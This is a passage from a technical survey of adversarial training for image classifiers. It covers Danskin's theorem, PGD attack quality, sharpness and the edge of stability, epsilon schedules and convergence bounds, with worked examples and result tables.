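For networks, Kanai and colleagues prove smoothness near a given setting of the weights in two cases. In the first, the worst input lies strictly inside the ball, at a peak of the loss. If the loss curves downwards from there by at least c in every direction, the smoothness constant is L_θθ + L_θx²/c. In the second, the worst input lies on the surface of an l2 ball, and a similar condition on the curvature gives a similar constant. The second proof does not apply to the l-infinity ball, which is a cube, because its edges and corners make the l-infinity norm non-differentiable.

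The constant grows as c shrinks, because a small change in the weights can move the top of a nearly flat peak a long way. Some defences deliberately flatten the loss as a function of the input, and Kanai and colleagues infer that this can make the loss less smooth as a function of the weights.

The interior-peak case does not cover ordinary ReLU networks. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proves that the cross-entropy loss of such a network never curves downwards as a function of the input, except possibly at the kinks of the ReLU units, so it cannot have a smooth peak inside the cube. For these networks, the l-infinity attack can find a peak only on the cube's surface or at a ReLU kink, where Kanai and colleagues' results do not apply.

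If the loss has several peaks, the adversarial example can jump between updates even when each peak moves smoothly, because the attack may find a different peak each time. PGD also causes jumps through its sign function, which reverses the step in a coordinate when the input slope there passes through zero. Kanai and colleagues attribute these jumps to the projection, but the projection only clips the input, and clipping is continuous.

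One proposed remedy for kinks in the loss is EntropySGD, an optimiser that replaces the loss at each point with a kind of soft average over nearby weights. The averaged loss is provably smooth on any bounded region, even if the original has kinks. With l-infinity training at ε = 8/255, EntropySGD raised the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 from 48.0% to 49.2% under AutoAttack. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.1% to 59.1%. However, accuracy on attacked training images was lower than with SGD, so the gains on test images could come from less overfitting and are not evidence that EntropySGD minimised the robust loss better.

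### Slow starts and restless endings

Liu and colleagues looked for these effects in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε from 0 to 8/255, and in a small convolutional network on MNIST, with ε up to 0.4. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and robust training error fell more slowly when ε was larger.

Training starts on a plateau. At random weights, the average robust loss on CIFAR-10 was between 2.303 and 2.307 for every ε, almost exactly ln 10, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. To leave the plateau, the network must learn features that still predict the right class under attack. In a linear model, the attacker cancels any signal weaker than ε, and something similar probably happens in a network that has learned only weak features.

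Some networks never leave the plateau. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training image is dead, and no perturbation can exploit it, so adversarial training tends to favour dead units. If a whole layer dies, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and the layers after it produce the same output for every image. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks at large ε.

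In the last 2,000 updates, by contrast, the minibatch gradients were close to zero under ordinary training and were larger at larger ε under adversarial training. The MNIST networks showed the same early and late patterns. Liu and colleagues interpret the late gradients as a sign that the weights are still bouncing between kinks, as their theorem would allow. Minibatch noise is another possible cause. An ordinary network can fit almost every training image, after which each image's gradient is nearly zero and the minibatch gradients hardly differ. At large ε, the robust loss of many images stays well above zero, so minibatch gradients would remain large even if the loss had no kinks.

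Liu and colleagues also tested the switching of perturbations more directly by moving the trained weights a small distance in two opposite directions, attacking the training images at both points, and measuring how similar the two sets of perturbations were. Along a random direction, the perturbations stayed almost the same and the robust error did not change. Along the direction in which the loss curves most, the perturbations differed far more and the robust error rose sharply.

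This is consistent with the idea that switches make the landscape rough, but it does not show that they cause the curvature. Moving millions of weights in a random direction barely changes what the network computes, whereas moving them in the most curved direction changes it a lot, and any large change in the network would also alter the perturbations.

The minima are also harder to connect by a path of low loss. After ordinary training, a curve of low loss usually connects two independently trained networks. Liu and colleagues trained curves between robust networks and found that the loss rose along them at larger ε.

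### Raising ε gradually

Since a large ε makes the plateau hard to leave, Liu and colleagues start with ε = 0 and raise it during training. Their linear schedule is

ε(d) = min(ε_target, ε_max · d/D),

where d counts passes through the data and D is the length of the schedule. On CIFAR-10 they set ε_max to 16/255 and the target to 8/255, so ε reaches its target halfway and then stays there. A cosine version rises more slowly at first.

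The table gives their test errors in percent. The last column shows the errors under 100 steps of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

| Network | ε during training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Error under AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, ε = 0.4 | constant | 1.56 | 8.58 | 15.18 |
| | cosine | 1.08 | 6.64 | 14.36 |
| | linear | 1.06 | 6.69 | 13.91 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, ε = 8/255 | constant | 28.25 | 56.22 | 58.18 |
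| | cosine | 25.06 | 56.06 | 57.83 |
| | linear | 23.56 | 56.09 | 57.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | constant | 18.62 | 55.00 | 57.26 |
| | cosine | 18.43 | 53.95 | 56.16 |
| | linear | 18.55 | 53.46 | 55.69 |

The clearest gain in robustness is for ResNet-18, where the linear schedule lowers the AutoPGD error by about 1.6 points and repeated runs vary by only 0.2. For VGG, the schedules mostly help on clean images, and the differences under attack are within the variation between runs. With a different attack loss, the cosine schedule had a slightly higher error than constant ε on VGG (58.88% against 58.65%), although Liu and colleagues say the schedules are consistently better. On MNIST, a random-search attack made the constant-ε network misclassify 19.58% of images, more than any gradient-based attack did, so the MNIST figures in the table understate the error.

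The full method also resets ε and the learning rate twice during training and combines the predictions of three saved networks. For ResNet-18, this lowered the PGD error from 55.00% to 48.98% with ε constant within each period. Adding the cosine schedule lowered it to 48.57%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the resets and combining three networks, and running three networks triples the computation at test time.

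The schedules help more with the reliability of training. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, with Adam at various constant learning rates, they gave good results over a wider range of rates than constant ε did, speeding up training at small rates and preventing divergence at large ones. Gradually raising the learning rate while keeping ε constant did not have the same effect. At a final learning rate of 0.0001, the results were worse than with a schedule for ε, and at 0.0003 and 0.001 some runs failed to converge.

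The narrowest MNIST networks failed to train at all with constant ε but gave competitive results with either schedule, so good weights existed that the optimiser had not found. When their small networks gave every image the same label, Mądry and colleagues attributed this to a lack of capacity. They may be right about those networks, but this kind of collapse does not prove that a network lacks capacity.

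### Curvature and the edge of stability

The loss can also curve between its kinks, and too much curvature makes gradient descent unstable even without an attacker. For the loss ½aw², which has curvature a, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. This factor is between −1 and 1 when a is below 2/η, so w moves closer to zero, but when a is above 2/η, w overshoots zero by more each time. With a = 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and 0.11 gives −1.2.

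The sharpness of a loss is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. If the loss is convex and quadratic, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. With momentum β, the threshold rises to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η for the usual β = 0.9.

In ordinary training, a neural network's sharpness rises to this threshold. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η. In one run with η = 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above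 200. When Cohen and colleagues reduced η from 2/200 to 2/300 in such a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

In this regime, the edge of stability, the standard argument that each step lowers the loss does not apply, but avoiding the regime slows training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 iterations with a step size small enough never to reach the threshold and 1,000 with a larger one.

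The pattern depends on the loss and the minibatches. With squared error, the sharpness keeps rising to the threshold, but with cross-entropy it usually drops at the end of training, because cross-entropy has little curvature for confident, correct predictions. Under SGD, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, and small batches and large step sizes keep it lower. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, extended the definition to minibatches and adaptive optimisers, and tested language models with up to 787 million parameters. The edge of stability was common in these models, but it disappeared when the learning rate became small enough or the batch size fell below a critical value.

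### Three measurements of sharpness under attack

Three studies of adversarial training seem to disagree about sharpness. Yao and colleagues found smaller Hessian eigenvalues after adversarial training, while Liu and colleagues found larger ones as ε increased. Feng and Paudice found that the sharpness rises and then drifts down, well below 2/η. The three studies' experiments on CIFAR-10 differ in almost every respect.

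| | Yao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum | gradient descent on all the data |
| Training attack | FGSM and four others | ten-step PGD | FGSM, repeated with PGD |
| l-infinity radius | 0.02 | up to 0.031 (8/255) | 0.008 to 0.016 (2/255 to 4/255) |
| Adversarial training | 10 passes after 100 ordinary ones | 200 passes | the whole run |
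| Compared with | the same network before the attack | networks trained at other ε | 2/η and ordinary training |

Yao and colleagues started from a normally trained network, for which they had halved the learning rate every five passes until it reached about 0.00000002 after 100 passes. They then reset the rate to 0.01 for adversarial training. Either the attack or the reset could have moved the network to a flatter region. They also tracked the largest eigenvalue during robust training and again found it lower than in ordinary training, so the reset is probably not the whole explanation.

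The largest eigenvalue also depends on the batch size. In ordinary training of one CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.64 with batches of 16 and 80 with batches of 2,048. Absolute values from studies with different batch sizes are therefore hard to compare.

The shape of the cross-entropy loss partly explains the result of Liu and colleagues, even without kinks. In logistic regression, each example contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. For an example with a score of 4 in favour of the correct label, p(1 − p) is 0.018. If the attack lowers the score to 2, it rises to 0.105, about six times as much. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, curvature increases with ε if the length of the weights is fixed and every attacked example remains correctly classified. Cross-entropy has the same property in networks. A larger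 ε leaves more examples with uncertain predictions, so the late drop in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues saw in ordinary training should be weaker.

Squared error does not flatten out in this way, and Feng and Paudice chose it because it shows the edge of stability most clearly. They trained four kinds of network, each with fewer than a million weights, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. Under ordinary training, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there in all but one setting. Under adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and declined over the longer run. The robust loss also oscillated at this stage but kept falling. The same pattern appeared with PGD, with l2 attacks and on SVHN.

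The definition of sharpness matters too. Feng and Paudice compute the Hessian with the attacked inputs held fixed and call this standard practice, citing both earlier studies. But Yao and colleagues mention only the training dataset in describing their Hessian, which suggests that they used unaltered images. If so, they measured the curvature of a different function from Feng and Paudice.

A Hessian computed with fixed inputs omits the movement of the worst perturbation as the weights change. If the worst input moves smoothly inside the ball, the true curvature of the robust loss is at least as large as the fixed-input value, because the attacker's adjustment can only add to the loss. If the worst input stays at a corner of the cube, the fixed-input value is exact until the worst input switches, but it omits the kink at the switch. In the cat example, gradient descent cycles forever even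 though both losses are straight lines with zero sharpness, well below 2/η = 200.

Low sharpness is therefore compatible with the scattered gradients that Liu and colleagues describe, and it does not guarantee that a step of size η lowers the robust loss. The findings of Yao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues, since both studies used cross-entropy and SGD with momentum. The length of training, the final learning rate and the images used to compute the Hessian could each explain the difference, but neither study isolates their effects.

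### Why the sharpness might fall

In adversarial training, the loss function changes at every step because the attacked inputs change. To test whether this alone lowers the sharpness, Feng and Paudice trained a convolutional network in the ordinary way and measured its sharpness on images with small random perturbations, redrawn at each iteration. The sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so a changing loss is not enough to lower it. But the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out, whereas an attack chooses all the changes to raise the loss. The random perturbations therefore change the loss far less than an attack of the same size.

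They also analyse a model small enough for a proof. It has two parameters, x and y, and the attacker shifts x by up to ε:

min over x, y of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of h((x + δ)y) ].

Here h is the Huber loss, with h(s) = s²/2 when |s| ≤ 1 and h(s) = |s| − 1/2 otherwise. The problem amounts to regression on a single example whose input and target are both zero, where the model predicts y(x + z) for input z. The attacker always chooses z to push x + z as far from zero as possible, so the robust loss is h((|x| + ε)y).

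Without an attacker, every point with x = 0 or y = 0 is a minimum. Gradient descent from the starting points in the theorem ends near x = 0, where the sharpness is y², and the final sharpness is just below 2/η, the largest stable value. With an attacker, only points with y = 0 are minima, because the factor |x| + ε is never below ε. The sharpness there is (|x| + ε)². Feng and Paudice prove that x ends up no larger than a constant times √η, which makes the final sharpness of order η + ε². With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, η + ε² is about 0.011, while 2/η is 200.

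The proof assumes that ε is fixed and positive, that η is small enough, and that training never lands exactly on a kink or on the boundary between the two parts of the Huber loss. It covers only the limit of infinitely many steps, and training may take many steps to get close to that limit. Once the loss is in its quadratic part, each step multiplies y by 1 − η(|x| + ε)². If |x| + ε is 0.03 and η is 0.01, halving y takes about 77,000 steps.

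In this model, y is also the sensitivity of the prediction to the input. The attack penalises that sensitivity, and reducing it moves the weights to a flatter region. Something similar may happen in networks, but a network has to use its input, whereas the best predictor in the model ignores it. The sharpness in the model also rises before it falls, because of the shape of the Huber loss. Training starts in the linear part, where the sharpness is 1. When it reaches the quadratic part, y is still large and the Hessian gains the term y². Feng and Paudice leave a general explanation of the decline to future work.

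## From an approximate attack to an update of the weights

Adversarial training computes the weight gradient at the perturbation that PGD found and treats that perturbation as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result about the derivative of a maximum, gives conditions under which ignoring this dependence still yields the correct gradient of the worst-case loss.

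### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example and write R(θ) for its robust loss. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, as the cube is. It also assumes that the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights, and that this gradient varies continuously with the weights and the perturbation. Several perturbations may tie for worst, so let S*(θ) be the set of all of them. When the weights move from θ in a direction h, the robust loss changes at the rate

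max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨h, ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)⟩.

The maximum appears because the tied perturbations separate as soon as the weights move, and the one whose loss grows fastest becomes the worst.

If the worst perturbation δ* is unique, the maximum has only one candidate and R has an ordinary gradient:

∇R(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y).

Holding δ* constant then gives the exact gradient of the robust loss, even though δ* changes with the weights. Suppose the loss is wδ − δ²/2 and |w| is below ε. The worst-case perturbation is δ* = w, so the robust loss is w²/2 and its derivative is w. Differentiating the original loss with respect to w while holding δ fixed gives δ, which equals w at δ*. The change in δ* doesn't affect the gradient because the loss has zero slope in δ at its maximum.

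Maini and colleagues write the theorem as this equality of gradients and note that it does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. The equality also requires that the worst perturbation is unique, or that all perturbations tied for worst give the same weight gradient.

Ties cause few problems when the loss is convex in the weights for every fixed perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem for this case. In that version, the subgradients of R are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the worst perturbations, so the gradient at any one of these perturbations is a subgradient. This is enough for the linear models above, because a small subgradient step brings the weights closer to the best ones even if it raises the loss. The loss of a neural network is not convex in the weights, so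 neural networks need a different argument.

### The disputed corollary

Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that if the weight gradient at any worst perturbation is not zero, its negative is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step that way lowers the robust loss. Their proof sets h equal to this gradient. The theorem gives the directional derivative of the robust loss along h as a maximum over the worst perturbations. This maximum is at least ‖h‖², which is positive, so the loss rises along h. They inferred that it falls along −h, which is valid where the loss has a gradient, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions.

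*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss at every learning rate. Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a simpler example in the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is wδ, with one weight w and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ is a worst-case perturbation. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent with learning rate η moves to w = −η and raises the robust loss from 0 to η.

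No step could help at w = 0 because it is already the minimum, but a gradient step can also raise the robust loss at a point that is not a minimum. Suppose the network in the example of the cat picture with two damaging perturbations has two weights, u and v. The loss is 2 + 2u + v under perturbation A and 2 − u + v under perturbation B, so the two tie at u = v = 0. The gradient under A is (2, 1), and a step of size η against it lowers the loss under A to 2 − 5η but raises the loss under B to 2 + η. A step against B's gradient, (−1, 1), raises the loss under A to 2 + η. Either step therefore raises the robust loss for every η, even though lowering v alone would reduce both losses.

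Exact ties are rare. The robust loss is locally Lipschitz in the weights, so it has a gradient at almost every point. At those points, all the worst perturbations share the same weight gradient, and the corollary is true for a small enough step. But the step may have to be very small. If the loss under B starts at 1.99 instead of 2, a step against A's gradient lowers the robust loss only when η is below 0.01.

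Near-ties seem to be common. Cevher reports that perturbations of the same image, optimised from different starting points, remain far apart but have similar losses. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the perturbations nearly at right angles to each other. These findings do not show how often a step backfires. That depends on whether the weight gradients conflict, as they do for A and B, and two distant perturbations could have almost the same weight gradient. In a minibatch of 128 images, a switch in one image also changes only one of the 128 terms in the average.

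Mądry and colleagues also relied partly on experiment, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. To address the problem of local maxima, they restricted the attacker to a region in which the perturbation PGD found is the worst, so that the theorem applies there. Unless other perturbations tie for the worst, this guarantees progress within that region, but the loss can still rise elsewhere in the cube.

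### Combining several gradients

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It works in four steps.

1. Run the attack from several starting points to get M perturbations of each example.
2. Compute the minibatch's weight gradient once for each set of perturbations.
3. Find the weighted average of these M gradients that has the smallest length, using weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
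4. Scale the result to length 1 and step against it.

For the cat, every weighted average of (2, 1) and (−1, 1) has second entry 1, so the shortest is (0, 1), with weights 1/3 and 2/3. A step of length η in the opposite direction lowers both losses by η. No other unit direction lowers the larger loss as fast. For |w| at zero, the gradients 1 and −1 average to 0, and there is indeed no descent direction.

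The method can only guard against the perturbations it has found. Each image in a minibatch could switch between its perturbations independently of the others, so three perturbations for each of 128 images give 3¹²⁸ combinations, and the method uses only three of them.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with their method than with PGD, and that training was more stable. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the network's internal signals using averages over the minibatch. For standard networks, which use ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better. Latorre and colleagues report this as a limitation and say that current theory cannot explain it. Conflicting gradients therefore show a defect in the theory, but there is little evidence that they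 are the main limit on training standard networks.

A test on text also casts doubt on DDi's gains. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied DDi to a film-review classifier, with l2 perturbations of the numerical vectors that represent the words. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack was 61%, but it fell to 23% once the attacker rescaled the model's scores to undo its extreme confidence. DDi's fourth step, which scales the gradient to length 1, caused this gap. Ordinary training with the same gradient scaling and no adversarial examples gave 53% before the attacker rescaled the scores and 21% after. The experiment did not cover images, so the CIFAR-10 gains may be genuine, but a comparison of DDi with PGD should scale both gradients in the same way.

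### What an imperfect attack does to the gradient

So far the attack has found an exact worst perturbation. When it falls short, the computed gradient is the true one plus an error b. If the robust loss has a gradient at the current weights and b is shorter than it, the update still points downhill, because

⟨∇R + b, ∇R⟩ ≥ ‖∇R‖² − ‖b‖ ‖∇R‖ > 0.

Near a smooth minimum, the true gradient shrinks and b can become larger than it. Neither a smaller η nor a larger minibatch removes this error. A larger minibatch averages out random variation between examples, but not an error that every example shares.

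A poor attack can also stop training on an example. Take the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w x), with w = 2, x = 0.6, y = 1 and ε = 0.2. On the clean input the score is 1.2 and the loss is zero. The worst perturbation, δ = −0.2, lowers the score to 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.2 and a weight gradient of −0.4. PGD started at the clean input stays there because the input gradient is zero. The weight gradient is also zero, so the update leaves w unchanged. A random start helps only if it lands below δ = −0.1, which happens one time in four. Cross-entropy is never completely flat, but its gradients become tiny when the network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1.

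### Measuring how far the attack got

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure the quality of an attack with a first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let g be the input gradient at the current perturbation δ. The FOSC value is the largest further increase in the loss that a straight-line approximation predicts anywhere in the cube:

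c = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩.

Each coordinate adds to c the absolute value of its slope times its distance from its best face, the face of the cube it should move towards. With ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and δ = (0.1, 0.05), the first coordinate is already at its best face and adds nothing. The second should be at −0.1, which is 0.15 away, so c = 1 × 0.15 = 0.15. c is zero when every coordinate with a non-zero slope is at its best face, or when the input gradient is zero.

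The attack can fail even when c is zero. In the hinge example, c is zero at the clean input, where the loss is at its minimum. The value of c bounds how much more the loss can increase only if the loss is concave in the input, meaning that it never rises above its tangents.

Wang and colleagues assume more than that in their convergence theorem. The loss must be strongly concave in the input, which means that it curves downwards by at least μ in every direction throughout the cube. The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit the weight gradient as in the bound of Liu and colleagues, with Euclidean distance for the input, and the input gradient must change by at most L_xθ times the distance the weights move. The minibatch gradients must have variance at most σ². If every attack reaches a FOSC value of at most δ_max, then after T updates with a suitable step size

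average of E‖∇R‖² ≤ 4σ √(LΔ/T) + 2L_θx² δ_max/μ.

Here R is averaged over all the examples, E denotes the expected value, Δ is the initial sub-optimality gap, and L = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/μ. The first term goes to zero as training gets longer, but the second comes from the imperfect attack and does not shrink with more weight updates.

Strong concavity implies that a perturbation with FOSC value c is within √(c/μ) of the worst one. The weight gradient at that perturbation is therefore wrong by at most L_θx √(c/μ), and squaring this bound gives the second term, up to a factor of 2. To halve the gradient length that this term allows, the attack must reduce the FOSC value to a quarter.

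The error term is zero when the attack is exact. The bound of Liu and colleagues still has a term proportional to ε in that case, because it allows the worst perturbation to jump. A strongly concave loss has only one worst perturbation in the cube, and it moves continuously with the weights, so assuming strong concavity rules out both the jumps and the counterexample to the corollary.

### A second bound, and the assumptions that fail

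Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, analyse a cheaper attack called YOPO. It runs m full backward passes through the network. After each one it takes n steps that recompute only the first layer's part of the gradient and reuse the rest. Their bound has the same first term as that of Wang and colleagues, plus a constant times

C₁ (1 − μ/L_xx)^(mn+1) + C₂ (n − 1)²,

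where L_xx limits how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The first part shrinks with the total number of steps. The second grows with n, because the reused gradient becomes more out of date as the input moves. More full passes always improve the bound, while more cheap steps help only up to a point. In experiments on MNIST with m = 5 and m = 10, robust accuracy after ten passes through the data did drop quickly once n was too large.

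The bound is a rough guide at best. C₂ can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The analysis also uses raw input gradients, whereas PGD for l-infinity perturbations uses only their signs. It measures the attack's error by the length of the input gradient, using an inequality that holds only if the loss peaks inside the ball. When the worst perturbation is at a corner of the l-infinity ball, the input gradient can stay large however long the attack runs. FOSC avoids this problem because it is zero at such a corner.

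Standard networks break the assumptions behind both theorems.

| Assumption | ReLU network under l-infinity attack |
|---|---|
| The weight gradient changes smoothly | It jumps where a ReLU unit switches on or off |
| The input gradient changes smoothly | It jumps at the same switches |
| The loss is strongly concave in the input | Between switches, cross-entropy never curves downwards at all |

Seidman and colleagues explicitly exclude ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues cite results that very large networks are nearly smooth, which may excuse the first two failures but not the third. They justify assuming strong concavity by linking the problem to distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against changes to the whole data distribution, but they also describe the inner problem as typically not concave.

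Smooth activation functions alone would not restore concavity. When Mądry and colleagues followed a straight line between two local maxima, the loss was lower in the middle than at either end, which is impossible for a concave function. Without concavity, a small FOSC value no longer implies that the perturbation is close to the worst one, and the error term in the theorem is no longer meaningful.

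The theorem needs a limit on the attack's error that holds throughout training. A fixed number of attack steps does not provide one, because training can change the network so that the attack stops working. This happened to the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM. At ε = 8/255, a wide network correctly labelled 90.3% of clean test images, 95.1% of those attacked with FGSM, and 0.0% of those attacked with seven-step PGD.

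Even an exact attack is valid only near the weights for which it was computed. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that adversarial training can fail to converge, even for a linear classifier, when the attacker and classifier take turns and each chooses its best response to the other's last move. Danskin's theorem supports a small weight update against the current perturbations, not a complete round of training on them.

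### Weak attacks first, strong ones later

Wang and colleagues also measured FOSC during training, using an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It was much lower after 10 passes through the data than after 60 or 100, which they took as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. When they used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes and PGD afterwards, the final network was more robust, and PGD reached lower FOSC values late in training.

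FOSC may also be low early on because the network barely responds to its input on the plateau where training starts. It can never exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, so a weak response makes it small everywhere in the cube. Starting with a weak attack at full ε probably helps in the same way as gradually increasing ε, by letting the network learn some features before they have to withstand strong attacks. The theorem does not support starting with a weak attack, because a larger attack error only makes its bound worse.

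Their full method lowers the target FOSC value linearly from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 passes, and stops attacking each image once its FOSC value reaches the current target. They compared it with training that uses PGD throughout, and with a curriculum that increases the number of PGD steps as training proceeds. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The C&W attack targets the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class instead of the cross-entropy.

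| Training attack | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD throughout | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Rising number of steps | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Falling FOSC target | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |

The gain is largest on clean images and less than one point against C&W. On a much wider network, the method reached 48.7% accuracy against PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The gap was smaller against C&W, at 47.3% compared with 46.8%. These are test accuracies, so they do not show whether the schedule also brought the robust training loss closer to its minimum.

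### The attack's own step size and number of steps

The attack step size α affects the outer problem through the error it leaves in the perturbation. PGD moves a coordinate by α regardless of the gradient's size, so it can overshoot. Suppose ε is 8 levels and the loss peaks where one coordinate has changed by 1 level. Starting from 0 with α = 2, the coordinate jumps between 0 and 2 and is always one level off. With α = 0.5, it reaches the peak in two steps and stays there. But if it starts from −8, ten steps of 0.5 take it only to −3.

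Overshooting matters less when the loss keeps rising all the way to a face of the cube, because clipping then holds the coordinate exactly at that face, even with a large α. The risk is instead that α is too small, since K steps can cross the cube only if Kα is at least 2ε.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with α between ε/8 and ε. Those trained with ε/2 or ε/4 were the most robust and had FOSC values closest to zero, although the distribution of the loss at the attacked images was almost the same for every α. The network trained with ε/8 did worst. The paper gives the number of attack steps as 20 in one place and 10 in another, which matters here because 20 steps of ε/8 can cross the cube and 10 cannot.

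At a fixed α of ε/6, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference to robustness. Ten such steps move a coordinate by at most 1.67ε, which is not quite enough to reach every corner, but the attack was still good enough. Three steps may be too few, since in the film-review experiments, increasing the attack steps from three to seven raised accuracy after the confidence correction from 23% to 31%. Combining five gradients instead of three, with seven steps each, did not improve it.

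Extra steps from the same starting point cannot move PGD from one local maximum to a better one. Restarting from a different point can find a better maximum, but Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per minibatch during training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

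## Step size and the speed of convergence

The step size η controls how far the optimiser moves the weights after the gradient is computed on the attacked inputs. For convex losses and a constant η, the subgradient bound on the error never falls below ηG²/2, where G is the largest subgradient length.

### Constant and decaying steps

Gradient descent on |w| can end exactly at this floor. From w = 0.95 with η = 0.1, it takes nine steps to reach 0.05, moves on to −0.05, and then alternates between the two. The loss stays at 0.05, which equals ηG²/2 because G is 1 here. Cutting η to 0.01 lowers the floor tenfold, but reaching it takes about ten times as many steps.

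Decaying steps remove the floor. If update i has step size ηᵢ, and D is again the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, then after k updates

lowest gap so far ≤ (D² + G² Σᵢ ηᵢ²) / (2 Σᵢ ηᵢ).

The bound applies to the best point so far because the subgradient method is not a descent method, as Boyd notes in lecture slides, so a single step can raise the loss. The gap goes to zero if the steps shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge give a rate of ln(k)/√k for steps of 1/√i and only 1/ln(k) for steps of 1/i. With D = G = 1, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 after the following numbers of updates.

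| Step size | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| constant, 0.05 | 400 |
| 1/√i | about 2,200 |
| 1/i | about 170 billion |

The constant step does best because it suits this target. Its guarantee never falls below 0.025, however long training runs, while the guarantees for the decaying steps keep improving. For convex losses with kinks in general, no method of this kind can converge faster than a rate of 1/√k.

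In practice, people usually keep the last weights rather than the best ones found. *Exact Convergence Rate of the Last Iterate in Subgradient Methods* (2023) shows that the last weights are not much worse. With the best constant step for N updates, the final gap is below DG√(1 + ln(N)/4)/√(N + 1). For the 43,000 updates in the CIFAR-10 recipe of Pang and colleagues, the factor √(1 + ln(N)/4) is about 1.9. The paper also proves that no single sequence of step sizes is optimal at every iteration, so the best schedule depends on when training will stop.

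All these bounds treat G as fixed. In logistic regression, however, each example's gradient contains the factor s, the probability of the wrong label under attack. As training succeeds, s shrinks, so a constant η can act like a decaying step. This requires robustly separable data, meaning that some linear classifier labels every point in every example's ball correctly. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that the robust loss then has no finite minimiser and approaches zero only as the weights grow. For larger ε, the loss has a unique finite minimiser, which can lie on a kink. At such a kink, s does not vanish and a constant step can keep overshooting.

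### A first step that raises the loss

Even on robustly separable data, kinks can disrupt training from the first update. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1 and input (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), where 0.1 appears 100 times, and ε = 0.2. Only the first coordinate exceeds ε, so the best classifier does not use the other 100.

Training starts at w = 0 with η = 1 and the usual convention sign(0) = 0. The first perturbation is therefore zero, and the first update uses the clean input, giving w = (0.5, 0.05, …, 0.05). The clean score becomes 1, but the absolute values of the weights sum to 5.5, so the attack subtracts 1.1 and leaves a score of −0.1. The robust loss rises from ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to 0.744. A smaller step does not prevent the rise, because the score under attack after the first update is −0.1η and the loss, ln(1 + e^(0.1η)), exceeds ln 2 for every positive η.

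In the second update, the attack changes each weak coordinate to −0.1. The update lowers the weak weights from 0.05 to about −0.0025, raises the first weight to 0.92, and reduces the loss to 0.416. But the weak weights are now negative, so the attack reverses direction and changes the weak coordinates to 0.3. The third update raises the weak weights to almost 0.1, and the loss returns to 0.715.

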